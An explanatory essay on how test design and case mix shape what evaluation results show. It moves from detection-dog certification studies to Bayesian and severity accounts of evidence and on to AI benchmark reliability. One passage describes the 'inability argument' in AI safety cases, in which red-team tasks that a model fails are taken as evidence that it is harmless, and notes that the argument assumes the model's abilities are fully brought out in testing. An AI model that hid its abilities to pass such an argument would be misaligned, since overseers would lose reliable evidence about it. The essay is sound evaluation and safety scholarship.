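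A change of handler can also affect performance. *You Are Not My Handler!* compares nine dogs working with a familiar and an unfamiliar handler. With the unfamiliar handler, their sensitivity was significantly lower, and three of the dogs did not work at all. Specificity did not differ significantly. The dogs also spent more time distracted with the unfamiliar handler, and the more distracted they were, the fewer targets they found. The study had only two handlers, so something other than familiarity may explain the difference. If familiarity is the reason, a test with the usual handler will overstate how well a dog performs just after it moves to a new one, while a test with an unfamiliar handler will understate how well it performs in its usual partnership.

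### A demanding test that predicted realistic searches

In the largest comparison of a certification test with realistic searches, the two gave similar results at two of three sites. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 working explosives teams in an office building, a university and a prison. Over two days, the teams did the searches in Standard 092, a US certification standard covering rooms, parcels, vehicles, luggage and a line-up of boxes. They also attempted scenarios that the researchers designed to resemble real deployments. *Insights from the field*, which reports interviews with handlers at two of the sites, mentions scenarios that involved screening people, searching piles of boxes and working outdoors among distractions.

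To meet the standard, a team must find at least 90% of the explosives and falsely alert to fewer than 10% of the blanks and distractors (harmless items with a smell). None of the 54 teams that completed at least one day would have passed. The best team found 88% of the explosives, with a false-alert rate of 6%.

| | Office building | University | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives found, standard searches | 41% | 62% | 44% |
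| The same, without the box line-ups | 38% | 72% | 42% |
| Explosives found, realistic scenarios | 45% | 65% | 30% |
| False alerts, standard searches without line-ups | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| False alerts, realistic scenarios | 7% | 15% | 13% |

At the first two sites, the overall scores on the standard and the scenarios did not differ significantly. With so few scenarios, a real gap of several points could go undetected, and without the line-ups, the scores are seven points apart at each site. Still, the scores are close for anyone deciding whether to trust a team.

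The scores of individual teams followed the same pattern. The eight teams that found more than 70% of the explosives in the standard searches averaged 79% there and 86% in the scenarios. The 15 weakest teams averaged 25% in the standard searches and 29% in the scenarios. Of the 21 teams that scored between 36% and 50% in the standard searches, two found 100% and 80% in the scenarios. Luck could easily explain one of these results, because each team had only four or five explosives to find in the scenarios. A team that finds 45% of explosives will find four out of four about once in 25 attempts.

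A demanding test can predict well partly because it reveals differences between teams. If every team passes a luggage search, a police force cannot use the result to choose between them. The teams' scores on Standard 092 ranged from below 35% to 88%, and the teams ranked in largely the same order in the scenarios.

The standard also included difficulties that matter at work. In the office building, the researchers taped the parcels shut, and on the first day only one team in 20 found a particular explosive in them. At the university, where the boxes were closed without tape, 70% of teams found it. Many handlers in the office building said they did not normally train or certify with closed boxes, although a real parcel bomb would be sealed. A test with loosely closed boxes would have missed this weakness. Experience could correct it, as eight of the 12 teams that searched taped parcels on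 the second day found the same explosive. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* reports a similar improvement after less than a day of training, although repeated practice could have contributed to it.

The dogs gave more false alerts to Sharpie pens than to any other distractor, and often alerted to anti-static bags. Trainers use the pens to label containers and the bags to store explosives, so some dogs had probably learned to associate these smells with a reward. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News that repetitive training makes it easy for dogs to find "cheats". A dog that searched for ink would have scored well in a test where only the containers holding explosives were marked.

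Making a test harder does not help if the difficulty comes from something unrelated to the work. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that long days, heat and the stress of an unfamiliar test may have lowered the scores. They cite an experiment in which dogs' accuracy with weak odours fell from about 87% to below 45% after exercise on a treadmill. A tired or hot dog would probably have done badly in both the standard searches and the scenarios, so the two sets of results would agree more closely with each other than with performance in ordinary work.

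The study also did not compare the standard with actual deployments. The scenarios used the same dogs at the same sites on the same days. Both parts were single-blind, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have given unintentional cues. Such cues would have raised both scores, so the similarity between the scores does not show how much either would fall in a double-blind search. Even a double-blind test may differ from a real search. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection*, which used such a test to certify dogs, notes that real sites may contain leftover odours that nobody planted.

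The prison results suggest that the standard may not predict performance equally well everywhere. The prison teams found 44% of the explosives in the standard searches but only 30% in the scenarios. Their alerts were also less informative in the scenarios. Leaving out the line-ups, a team was 4.7 times as likely to alert to an explosive as to a blank or distractor in the standard searches, but only 2.3 times as likely in the scenarios. Karpinsky and colleagues think these teams had trouble telling explosives from distractors, but the cause is unknown.

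## What passing and failing an easy test each show

Brisbin and Austad needed only three dogs to cast doubt on police identifications, because the dogs failed with a person they knew well. Had the dogs passed, the police would have gained little support. The same asymmetry applies whenever somebody uses an easy test to judge whether a candidate (a dog, a student or a language model) can do a harder task:

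1. The claim is that the candidate can do the hard task.
2. Nearly all candidates who can do the hard task pass the easy test.
3. Many candidates who cannot do the hard task also pass the easy test.
4. A pass is therefore almost as common among incapable candidates as among capable ones, so it barely separates them.
5. A failure is rare among capable candidates and much more common among incapable ones, so it counts strongly against the claim.

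How strongly a test result supports or undermines a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that 98% of capable candidates and 80% of incapable ones pass an easy test. For the claim that a candidate is capable, the ratio for a pass is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. The ratio for a failure is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, so an incapable candidate is ten times as likely to fail as a capable one.

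To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, an evaluator also needs a prior probability, which is how probable the claim was before the test. If it was 30%, the odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Under Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives odds of 0.525 (a probability of 34%) after a pass and 0.043 (4%) after a failure. The results are very different for a hard test that 85% of capable candidates and 10% of incapable ones pass.

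| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Capable candidates who pass | 98% | 85% |
| Incapable candidates who pass | 80% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Probability of the claim after a pass | 34% | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Probability of the claim after a failure | 4% | 7% |

Out of 1,000 candidates, 854 would pass the easy test and 146 would fail it. The probability after the test, averaged over all 1,000, has to equal the evaluator's initial 30%. Because most candidates pass, a pass can raise the probability only slightly, while a failure lowers it a lot.

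In this example the hard test is better overall, since failing it is nearly as strong evidence that a candidate is incapable as failing the easy one. The easy test may still be useful if it is cheap, because it would remove 140 incapable candidates and only six capable ones, leaving fewer for the hard test. Passing 11 easy tests would be slightly stronger evidence of ability than passing the hard test once if the easy tests were independent, but they are unlikely to be, because a dog that passes once by going for the freshest scent can pass the next ten in the same way.

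### Severe testing

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a claim earns support only by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Deborah Mayo has built a theory of statistical evidence on this idea. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that a result supports a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. Severity is the probability of that worse result. Mayo takes the term from Popper but thinks he never worked the idea out adequately. Mayo (2006) also objected that his defenders recommended severe testing without showing that any method of testing was actually severe. She calculates severity from a test's error rates. In the worked example, a pass has a severity of 20% in the easy test and 90% in the hard one, because those are the shares of incapable candidates who would have failed.

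The same result can test a modest claim severely and a more ambitious claim hardly at all. In Mayo's example, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of one degree. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 98%, but the severity falls to 84% for the claim that it is above 151 and to 16% for the claim that it is above 153. Similarly, six correct choices in the AKC ring severely test the claim that a dog is not guessing, but hardly test the claim that it recognises its handler as an individual.

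Passing an easy test is at best poor evidence on both this account and the likelihood account, but only the likelihood account counts it as evidence at all. By the likelihood calculation, the pass raises the probability of the claim from 30% to 34%. Under the minimal requirement that *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) calls "weak severity", the pass does not warrant the claim, because the candidate would probably have passed even if the claim were false.

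A likelihood ratio also depends on the rival explanation. A dog that recognises its handler always chooses correctly, so it is 531,441 times as likely as a guessing dog to make six correct choices. But a dog that knows only the smell of the handler's hands would also choose correctly every time, so against that rival the ratio is one. Mayo warns against relying on the more flattering comparison. A single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite ratio, but it does little to show that the figure is 90%. An evaluator using likelihood ratios can avoid this mistake by comparing the claim with every way it could be false, but then has to know how often incapable candidates of all kinds would pass. Severity depends on the same number, and *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) criticises Mayo's account for offering no general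 way to calculate it.

The accounts also disagree about whether to consider results that could have occurred but did not. Suppose a dog chooses correctly between two jars in 15 of 20 trials. This result is 12 times as likely from a dog that is right 70% of the time as from one that guesses, whether the trainer planned 20 trials or stopped when the results looked good. For Mayo, the trainer's plan matters because the freedom to stop gives a guessing dog more chances to look skilled. With 20 planned trials, a guessing dog would do this well about 2% of the time. If the trainer can stop at any point, the guessing dog's chance of ever producing results that favour the 70% hypothesis by at least 12 to 1 could be higher, but it is at most one in 12. This limit holds only if the trainer chose both hypotheses beforehand, because someone who looks at the results first can always find a hypothesis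 that fits them.

The two sides also disagree about prior probabilities. In Mayo's blog post *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), a student called Isaac gets marks that nearly all college-ready students get but only 5% of unready students do. In his town, only one student in 1,000 is ready. Using that rate as the prior gives Isaac a 2% chance of being ready, and the philosopher Peter Achinstein argued that passing such a test is not a good enough reason to believe that a student is ready. Mayo replied that the town's rate is not Isaac's own probability. She also objected that the same marks would count as strong evidence for a student from a town where most are ready. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) notes that Mayo accepts the calculation for a patient drawn at random from a population with a known rate of disease, and concludes that such examples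 do not settle the dispute.

### Choosing a test

Let *a* be the share of capable candidates who pass and *b* the share of incapable ones who pass. The likelihood ratio for a failure is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), so a failure can be convincing evidence against the claim that a candidate is capable when hardly any capable candidates fail. The ratio for a pass is *a*/*b*, so a pass strongly supports the claim when hardly any incapable candidates pass. An evaluator who wants to refute the claim should therefore give the candidate every advantage, and one who wants to support it should remove those advantages.

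Social scientists choose cases in much the same way. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, recommends "most likely" cases for refuting a proposition and "least likely" ones for confirming it. In the 1960s, John Goldthorpe and colleagues tested the thesis that well-paid workers in Britain were losing their working-class identity. They chose Luton, a prosperous industrial town where the thesis was most likely to hold, and found a distinct working-class culture even there. Robert Michels wanted to support his thesis that a few people come to control every organisation, so he studied a grassroots organisation with strong democratic ideals, where it seemed least likely to hold.

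In Flyvbjerg's example, a clinic investigating whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules. If the solvents had caused damage there, they had probably done so in more careless workplaces too. But if the clinic had found no damage, it would have learned little about the careless ones.

If a test gives candidates too much help, failing it is only weak evidence that they lack the ability. For example, if 98% of capable candidates and 95% of incapable ones pass, a failure lowers the probability that a candidate is capable only from 30% to 15%. Useful help removes obstacles unrelated to the ability, such as an unfamiliar handler or confusing instructions. Giving away the answer would let everybody pass, so the test could not show that anyone lacked the ability.

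It can also be hard to tell what counts as an advantage. Flyvbjerg chose to study urban planning in Aalborg because rational planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. He reasoned that if planning gave way to power in Aalborg, it would do so everywhere. Halfway through the study, he realised that the local chamber of commerce was also unusually powerful, so the case was not a favourable one. An evaluator who assumed that dogs would find 13 kg of explosive more easily than 30 g would have made a similar mistake.

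AI developers rely on failure in a favourable test when they argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes this "inability argument". A red team (people who look for ways to cause harm) identifies dangerous strategies and designs tasks that any model capable of those strategies should be able to do. The developers then train the model on these tasks, and it still fails. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that training reliably brings out the model's abilities and that the model will not acquire the missing ability while in use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on such arguments early on but will need others once models cross dangerous thresholds.

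### When a failure proves little

The argument assumes that a candidate who can do the hard task can also do the easy one. This is usually true of people. Anyone good at calculus, for example, can do simple arithmetic. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, tested this in language models. They paired each easy question with a harder one that needed the same steps and more. One easy question asks for the number of bedrooms in two houses, and the harder one asks for the number of windows in those bedrooms. When GPT-4 Turbo solved a harder question, it also solved the easier one 92.2% of the time, on average across maths, coding and instruction-following. The figure for the weakest of the 19 models was 51%.

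Even for GPT-4 Turbo, failing an easy maths question once was weak evidence that it would fail the harder version. It solved 92.8% of the harder questions overall, and its published scores imply that it would still have solved about 78% of those whose easier version it got wrong (0.928 × 0.032/0.038). Yang and colleagues attribute some of its inconsistency to misreading and to distraction by irrelevant details, which may not recur on the next question.

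Newer models are much stronger, but tasks that are easy for people may still be hard for them. Language models have performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a university programming contest, but they sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, and the best model was right 97.8% of the time. People and models tended to find different kinds of task difficult. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and much better at counting objects, which was among the models' weakest areas. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one model got wrong, so the results exaggerate how common such failures are.

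A single failure may not show that a model cannot do the easy task. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each task and ran each version six times. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of a task's four versions, all its failures were on a single version in 61 to 85% of cases. Before treating a failure as a refutation, an evaluator should therefore check that it recurs when the wording or picture changes slightly.

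A candidate may also fail because it has never learned what the test requires, as may have happened to the dogs that had practised only with hand scent. Three papers from 2025 addressed a similar question, why AI models fail at long puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* found that the accuracy of several models collapsed as puzzles got longer, and attributed this to a basic limit on their reasoning. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires 2ᴺ − 1 moves for *N* discs, so eight discs take 255 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argued that the models knew the method, since they could write a short program for it, but did not write out long lists of moves. It conceded that most of them failed well before they ran out of room. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* then asked for only a few moves at a time, and the models still failed consistently at about eight discs. The format of the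 answer therefore cannot explain all the failures.

Models sometimes fail a test because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, made up of problems that models often failed. Flawed automatic checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the audited problems, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The best models were failing about 19% of the benchmark at the time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

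Even a modest number of faults can greatly weaken the evidence from a failure. Suppose faults in the worked example's easy test cause one in ten of the candidates who would otherwise have passed to fail, whether or not they are capable. A failure then lowers the probability of the claim to 15% instead of 4%. The likelihood ratio of a pass does not change, because the faults reduce the pass rates of capable and incapable candidates by the same proportion.

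### When a pass is good evidence

Passing an easy test is stronger evidence of capability when few incapable candidates would pass. If 20% of them would pass instead of 80%, a pass would raise the probability that a candidate is capable from 30% to 68%, even though the test would be no harder for capable candidates. Evaluators can make incapable candidates less likely to pass by removing shortcuts, as blind testing does for drug dogs.

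A pass is also stronger evidence if there are independent reasons to think that the easy and hard tasks draw on the same ability. Yang and colleagues designed their maths questions this way, with each harder question containing the steps of the easier one. The nine models that scored best on the easy questions also scored best on the harder ones, in the same order. The easy scores were a good guide to which models were stronger, but a pass mark would have lost most of this information. Ten models scored at least 70% on the easy questions, and their scores on the harder ones ranged from 23% to 94%.

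## How the mix of cases changes a score

Most tests contain both easy and hard cases, so the average score depends on the proportion of each. In an invented example, a firm wants a language model to answer its customers' questions. The test contains few disputes, but this firm's customers bring many.

| | Accuracy | Share of test | Share of working cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 95% | 60% | 20% |
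| Unusual questions | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Disputes | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Average score | | 85% | 63% |

The model answers each kind of question exactly as well for customers as it did in the test. Its average is 22 points lower only because customers ask more of the questions it tends to get wrong.

### The gap as a covariance

To derive what determines the size of this gap, let *aᵢ* be the accuracy on cases of kind *i*, *pᵢ* their share of the test and *qᵢ* their share of working cases.

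1. The test score is *T* = Σ *pᵢaᵢ*, and performance in use is *U* = Σ *qᵢaᵢ*.
2. Let *wᵢ* = *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*, which is how many times as common a case is in use as in the test. Here it is 1/3 for routine questions, 1 for unusual ones and 5 for disputes.
3. Since *qᵢ* = *pᵢwᵢ*, performance in use is *U* = Σ *pᵢwᵢaᵢ*, the average of *w* × *a* over the test cases.
4. The average of *w* over the test cases is Σ *pᵢwᵢ* = Σ *qᵢ* = 1.
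5. So *U* − *T* is the average of *w* × *a* minus the average of *w* times the average of *a*. This is the definition of a covariance:

*U* − *T* = Cov(*w*, *a*)

A covariance is negative when one quantity tends to be high where the other is low. Performance in use therefore falls below the test score when the model does worse on the cases that become more common. In the example, routine questions contribute 0.6 × (1/3 − 1) × (0.95 − 0.85) = −0.04, unusual questions contribute nothing, and disputes contribute 0.1 × (5 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.85) = −0.18. The total is −0.22, a drop of 22 percentage points.

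There is no gap if the model is equally accurate on every type of question, or if the change in the mix is unrelated to difficulty. The test can also understate the model's performance. At a firm where 80% of questions are routine, 15% unusual and 5% disputes, the same model would score 90%, higher than on the test.

### Gans's model of adoption

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses an economic model to study what happens when organisations adopt AI systems based on benchmarks. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The right answers follow a random walk along the line, so the system's expected error is largest in the middle of a gap between these points, and larger in wide gaps than in narrow ones. Users' tasks are spread evenly along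 the line. A user's loss is proportional to the squared error, and users cannot tell in advance which tasks fall in a wide gap.

Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. A benchmark that takes one task from each gap corresponds to the 5-metre average, while users' experience corresponds to the 6.8-metre one. In the basic version of the model, users' average error is twice what such a benchmark indicates. More generally, the ratio is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean.

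A firm that trusts this benchmark will adopt the system as soon as the benchmark implies an average benefit, but its workers will be worse off relying on the system unless it is twice as reliable as that. Adding more known points at random shortens the average gap between them, but the reliability workers need is still twice the level at which the firm adopts. Users gain most when the developer closes the widest gap, but the benchmark gives equal credit for closing any gap.

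Checking each task first can make a weak system useful. At the point where relying on the system for every task brings no benefit on average, Gans's formula implies that a user who could identify and skip the unreliable tasks would still gain about a third of the value of a perfect system. Checking is worthwhile if this gain outweighs the effort it takes.

The factor of two depends on the assumptions that the benchmark counts each gap once, however wide, and that users' tasks are spread evenly. But developers may gather the most data on the most common tasks. Users would then encounter wide gaps less often than in the model, and a benchmark could even understate how well the system serves them.

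A retitled version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), states more generally that losses in use exceed benchmark losses exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are those the system handles worst. The covariance formula shows that usage has to be compared with the test's own mix. For example, a firm with 50% routine questions, 30% unusual ones and 20% disputes uses the model most for what it does best, yet the model would score 79.5% there instead of 85%. Gans recommends that providers publish scores by task category so that each organisation can reweight them.

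### When reweighting repairs the estimate

Reweighting means multiplying the accuracy in each category by that category's share of the cases that occur in use, then adding the results. In the first example, this gives the 63% without further testing. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) applies the method to language models under two conditions: every kind of case that occurs in use must also occur in the test, and results for a given kind must be the same in both.

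Even then, the new estimate is less precise. A test of 1,000 questions in the original mix contains only 100 disputes, but they count for half of the reweighted score. The standard error rises from 1.0 to about 2.6 percentage points, and the firm would need 6.5 times as many questions in the same mix to bring it back to 1.0. Adding only disputes would take fewer new questions.

Broad categories can also hide differences in difficulty. If this firm's disputes are harder than those in the test, the model will get fewer than 40% of them right, and the reweighted score will be too high. Finer categories reduce this problem, but *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) warns that when many features describe a case, it is often hard to get a stable estimate of how much more common that case is in use than in the test. Its method matches only a few chosen features of the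 working cases, which is enough if accuracy depends on little else. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) attempts a much finer adjustment. It estimates how likely each programming prompt would be in an old benchmark and in a new one, then reweights a model's old results to predict its score on the new one.

### Cases that the test leaves out

Reweighting can't correct for kinds of cases that never occur in the test, because there are no results to reweight. Suppose 30% of a firm's cases are of a kind missing from the test, and the model gets 85% of the rest right. The test results are then consistent with an overall accuracy anywhere from 59.5%, if the model fails all the missing cases, to 89.5%, if it gets them all right.

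Benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, omit a large share of human work. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval had the broadest coverage of any agent benchmark examined, at 47.8% of human work activities, and all the benchmarks combined covered 56.5%. They provide no direct evidence of how well agents do at the remaining activities.

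Past decisions can also remove cases from a test. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a hiring system. An employer usually learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so a test on past employees contains hardly anyone like the applicants it used to reject. The system may be accurate for past employees but inaccurate for those applicants.

### When the right answers change

Suppose a model answers questions about tax, and then the law changes. People still ask the same questions in the same proportions, but some of the right answers have changed. Every weight *w* is 1, so reweighting leaves the old score unchanged, even though the model may now be wrong much more often.

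*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the drop in performance caused by a change in the mix of inputs from the drop caused by a change in how inputs relate to correct answers. The method can compare this relationship only for inputs that occur in both settings. For example, a question that people began asking only after a law changed has no earlier result to compare with.

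Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do in a new setting. It applies to a classifier *h* that sorts inputs into two classes:

*ε*ᵤₛₑ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₜₑₛₜ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

The two *ε* terms are the classifier's error rates in use and in the test. The term *d* measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings. Two classifiers of the kind under study may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and *d* is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. An evaluator can estimate *d* without knowing any right answers. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest sum of test and in-use error rates that any single classifier of this kind can achieve.

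The proof compares *h* with that best classifier, *h*\*. In use, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½*d* more often in use than in the test, and in the test they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding ½*d* and these error rates gives the bound.

An evaluator cannot work out *λ* from the test alone, because *λ* includes an error rate in use, and measuring that requires right answers for working cases. An evaluator with enough of those answers could score the model on them directly. If the tax questions are yes-or-no and the new law reverses 40% of the answers, *d* is zero because the questions are the same. But *λ* is at least 40%, because any classifier must get each reversed question wrong either before or after the change. A model that used to be wrong 15% of the time could now be wrong 55% of the time, if it previously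 got all the reversed questions right.

Ben-David and colleagues were mainly interested in settings where *λ* is small. Their example is a spam filter for a new user, which should work if people generally agree about what is spam. But the filter's score on other people's email cannot confirm that the new user agrees with them. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes another example in which similar inputs and a low test error do not guarantee good performance.

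The bound is also hard to use as a numerical forecast, because the theorem adds an allowance for sampling error when an evaluator estimates *d* from a sample, and this allowance can be large. For a very simple kind of classifier (with a VC dimension, the theorem's measure of complexity, of 10) and 10,000 inputs from each setting, the allowance alone is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence.

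### Rare targets

A change in the mix of cases can make alerts much less trustworthy even if a dog or filter is as good as before. Suppose the invented detection dog, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, searches 10,000 bags.

| | Half contain the target | One in 100 contains the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alerts | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 95% | 15% |
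| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 95% |

When targets are rare, the dog checks many more empty bags, where it can give a false alert, and far fewer bags that contain a target, where it can give a correct one. Each alert therefore becomes less reliable, even though overall accuracy rises slightly because the dog is better with empty bags than with bags that contain a target. For 95% of alerts to be correct when one bag in 100 contains the target, the dog could give a false alert on only about one empty bag in 2,000, instead of one in 20.

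Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. It would be too low to justify an arrest, but it is high enough to justify opening a bag that might contain a bomb. The same calculation applies to a filter for dangerous requests to a chatbot. If half the requests in its test are dangerous but hardly any requests from actual users are, most of the people it blocks may be harmless.

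### Patients who are clearly ill or clearly well

The calculation for rare targets assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change too. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a medical test can seem more accurate than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of ill and healthy people. This problem became known as spectrum bias. They thought broader studies might have prevented the early optimism and later disappointment over two tests, one of them for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance that some cancers raise in the blood.

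*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the mix of cases changes a test's measured accuracy. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors may diagnose diabetes, for instance, when fasting blood glucose reaches a certain threshold. Any measurement has some error, which is most likely to misclassify people close to the threshold. A study that compares severely ill patients with very healthy volunteers has few such people, so its test will seem more accurate. In one of the paper's simulations, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when 20% of people were ill. With the same share of ill people but fewer borderline cases, the figures rose to 98% and 99%.

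In their hypothetical example, Dr B wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One study compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. With 10% of patients infected, Dr B would expect a positive result to be right 78% of the time. But a study of the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so a positive result would be right only half the time. Adjusting for the rarity of the disease therefore does not correct for a study that included too few borderline patients.

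Spectrum effects can make a test look worse as well as better. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test developed among hospital patients with a suspected disease will typically have lower sensitivity but higher specificity when doctors use it to screen the public, so it would miss a larger share of people who are ill but give false alarms for a smaller share of those who are well. They therefore prefer the neutral term "spectrum effect". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* adds that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group.

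### Long tasks

Task length is part of the mix too. If a task requires every step to succeed, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time with independent errors, the agent will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰) and 37% of 100-step tasks. A benchmark of short tasks would therefore overstate how often the agent finishes long ones.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this idea with results from the research organisation METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. He found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter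 of two-hour ones. To succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, it would need tasks about a third as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a larger difference, with agents reaching 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter.

Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish this, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half of all tasks and 95% in the other half. It will complete 51% of 50-step tasks and 46% of 100-step tasks. If every task had the same constant risk per step, the 100-step figure would be the square of the 50-step figure, or 26%. The risk therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task,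 because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by step 50 and mainly easy ones are left.

Repeated runs of the same tasks can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the risk were constant within each task, and long and short tasks had the same spread of difficulty per minute. Tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time would then be four times as long as tasks on which it has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. In an analysis of METR's data cited by Zhao, they were only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. In Zhao's model, this implies that the risk rises during a task, unless the early steps of long tasks are harder than those of short ones.

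Four experiments by Zhao with two openly available models suggest that this exception matters. When he asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists the models had to consult. Per-step accuracy measured on short tasks may therefore be too high for long ones, and multiplying it across all the steps would overstate success. But agents that notice and correct their mistakes would do better than this calculation implies. Ord thought this might explain why people's success in METR's data fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant risk of failure.

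### The best of many scores

Choosing the highest of several scores can also overstate performance. Suppose 20 systems would each get 70% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a test of 200 questions, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points, so some systems will score above 70% by chance and others below it. If these chance differences are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 76%, but the system that earned it will average 70% on a new set of similar questions.

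A longer test reduces the inflation. With 1,000 questions, the best score would average about 73%. The inflation is also smaller when systems tend to get the same questions right, because their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the best score on the 200-question test averages about 74%. The inflation is usually smaller still when a developer runs one system many times on the same questions and reports the best run, because only the variation between runs can raise the best score.

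Real differences between systems make the winner's score more informative. If the systems' true abilities vary as much as luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the average will be real. The winner is still the best choice on the evidence, even though its score is too high. The developer can find out how good it is by testing it once more, by itself, on new questions.

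## Machine-learning benchmarks repeated under stricter conditions

Machine-learning models can have advantages in testing similar to those that make a dog test easier than real work. Researchers have repeated several well-known benchmarks with one of these advantages removed.

| In dog tests | In benchmarks | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| The handler's scent, or samples from training | Contamination | Newly written questions |
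| Cues from people who know the answer | Shortcuts in the questions or images | Data from somewhere without the cue |
| Help from the usual handler | A setup tailored to one model | The same setup for every model |
| Lenient marking | Automatic scoring that accepts incomplete answers | Expert review, or a rule that every attempt must succeed |

The comparison between dogs and models is inexact in places. A dog that knows its handler's scent still has to find it on an object, while a model that has memorised an answer can skip the task entirely. Automatic scoring can be too strict as well as too lenient. A dog also learns from every run, whereas evaluators can ask a model the same question a hundred times without changing the model.

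A bigger difference is how people use the score. A police force needs to know whether a dog finds enough explosives for officers to rely on it. Many benchmarks are meant to show which of several models is best, and a test that inflates every score by ten points still puts the models in the right order.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and for almost a decade researchers competed to build models that could name the object in each one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) made a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same image-hosting site, uploaded in about the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, with the best model falling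 from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new test than older ones. If the drop had come from years of tuning models to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most, because they would have benefited most from that tuning. Recht and colleagues found that a model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so two models that had scored 75% and 80% would score about 63% and 69%. The ranking also hardly changed. The model that had ranked first came third, the one that had ranked fourth came first, and the early model AlexNet was 64th both times.

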